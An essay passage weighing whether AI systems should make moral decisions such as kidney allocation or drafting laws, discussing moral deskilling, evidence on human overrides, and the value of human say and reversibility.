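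PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which language models tended to favour doing nothing over acting, and gave answers that depended on whether the question called for a yes or a no. In everyday dilemmas, human participants showed neither bias. An AI could judge better than people on average and still have a consistent fault that they do not share.

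Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, argues that practical wisdom depends on moral skills. New technology may erode these skills, much as automation devalued machinists' skills, though Vallor thinks it could also help people develop them. Brian Patrick Green, in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*, attributes the loss of moral skills to lack of practice, which is likely if people delegate moral decisions to AI.

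The evidence so far that people lose skills by relying on AI comes from areas other than moral judgement. According to MIT News' *Consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, people who relied on AI to check facts for a month became worse at detecting misinformation without it. The article also cites a 2025 study in which doctors who used AI became worse at detecting cancer on their own. In a survey reported by Scientific American, 77 per cent of physicians worried about losing skills through reliance on AI. Moral skill might fade similarly, but this would be harder to detect because there is no answer key for moral decisions.

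Still, people can practise without making the final decision, as pilots do in simulators. The table uses the invented figures from the start of this section.

| Arrangement | Decisions in 100 that pass |
|---|---|
| The AI decides, and the committee judges the same cases separately for practice | 92 |
| The committee decides 5 cases drawn at random, and the AI decides the rest | 91.4 |
| The committee can override the AI in every case | 86 |

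Practice without consequences may not keep people sharp, so letting them decide a few real cases could be worth the small number of extra mistakes. The first two arrangements both give the committee practice with far fewer extra mistakes than the six per 100 decisions that a general power to override would cause.

### What evidence would settle the worry

A long record would help, but it would have to be very long to rule out rare disasters. If an AI makes no serious mistake in *n* independent cases, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its true rate of serious mistakes is below 3/*n*. After 300 such cases, the rate could still be 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases.

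Even that would not reveal a mistake in the standard itself. If the hospital's standard ignores something that matters, an AI could pass every test and still ignore it. The evidence would be stronger if the AI met several standards at once, including some its developers did not train it to meet, and if its answers stayed the same when only the wording of a question changed.

The hospital could also test whether the AI persuades doctors who disagree with it through its reasons and not just its polish. If it does, there would be less need for insurance. But the test works only if the doctors can tell good reasons from bad, so some people have to keep their moral skill just to collect the evidence.

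Human values may be wrong too, and people once defended slavery. But different committees make different mistakes, so one hospital can learn from another. If every hospital used the same AI, they would all make the same mistakes and have no other practice to compare them with. Several AIs built in different ways would provide some variety, though perhaps less than it appears if their developers trained them on similar data.

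### The case for letting the machine decide

The opposing argument has four steps:

1. The main purpose of a moral decision about other people is to treat them rightly.
2. The AI, by assumption, treats them rightly more often than people do.
3. People who can override the AI make its decisions worse overall.
4. So giving people the final say harms those affected, mainly for the benefit of those who decide.

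There is evidence of the kind of harm described in the third step. Huq reports that differences between judges rose sharply after the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005. One study found that being assigned a harsh judge might add six months to a defendant's sentence. Studies of probation officers found that their overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate. In 2018 the city of Flint, under pressure from residents, stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes and went back to having people decide where to look, and they found far fewer. Boerstler and colleagues also found that people were inconsistent when choosing between kidney patients.

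In Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*, the ethicist Nikolaj Møller argues that we should follow a better moral judge for the same reason that people who are bad at maths rely on a financial adviser's calculations. In the hospital, if each of the six extra wrong decisions shortens a patient's life by four years, patients lose 24 years of life for every 100 kidneys because doctors can override the machine. Anyone who defends the doctors' power to override should be willing to justify that loss to the patients' families.

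Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object that arguments from human flaws leave out the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. The thought experiment assumes that the AI handles these considerations well, so their objection is a doubt about whether an AI ever could.

The evidence on overrides is also limited because whether someone reoffends or a pipe is defective is a matter of fact, while a moral override can be "worse" only by some standard. If the standard is the doctors' own considered judgement, they have little ground for complaint, because the AI follows that judgement more often than they do. Patients who reject the doctors' values can still complain. The case for the machine is therefore stronger against giving doctors the final say than against letting patients contest those values.

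### A couple, a committee and a country

Møller imagines Ann and Greg, who want a family but worry about the environmental effects of having a child. A moral adviser app tells them not to have children. People already take personal questions to AI. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* mentions a former software engineer who used Claude to help decide whether to leave a job and how to tell her parents.

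The argument from understanding is strongest here. Ann and Greg will have to live with the decision for decades and would bear most of the harm of choosing badly, so they can reasonably value making the choice for its own sake. A private question about somebody else is different. In one of Møller's examples, a person wonders whether a colleague is being harassed. If the AI is a better judge of that, ignoring its judgement could leave the colleague without help.

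On the kidney committee, the doctors' mistakes harm patients, so the doctors' wish to decide for themselves counts for little. The AI could choose between A and B under published weights, while people set the weights, hear complaints and practise on real or past cases. The committee would answer publicly for the weights, which would also help to close the responsibility gap. Most of the committee's work would matter for its results, but patients and the public might want a say in the weights for its own sake.

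Suppose the AI drafts a law for millions of people that presumes they consent to organ donation unless they object, and that would save 1,000 more lives a year than the law voters prefer. The demand for a say is strongest here because a law coerces people who reject its values. Human involvement also matters more as insurance against the machine's mistakes, because each law is a single decision with little record to check, and any mistake applies to everyone. But the case for the machine is also strongest here, because voting against its law would lead to 1,000 more deaths a year, including some people who voted for it or were too young to vote.

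Legislators could publish the AI's draft and its reasons, debate them, and adopt the law with a date for review. If voters still refused, people who value voting only for its results would have a reason to impose the law anyway. Those who value self-government for itself would have to accept the resulting deaths. Democracies already accept avoidable deaths when voters reject lower speed limits.

Møller also imagines a future in which everyone must by law obey a device called a Philosopher King. Corruption falls and decisions become less biased, but people no longer make their own moral choices, and they disagree about whether the gain was worth it. Voters might come to choose something like this freely. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that public preferences for human decisions may in time give way to demands for decisions by AI. Handing over moral decisions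 by vote would be more legitimate than imposing a machine without consent, but only while people could reverse the vote. To use that power well, enough of them would need to be able to judge whether the machine was still deciding well.
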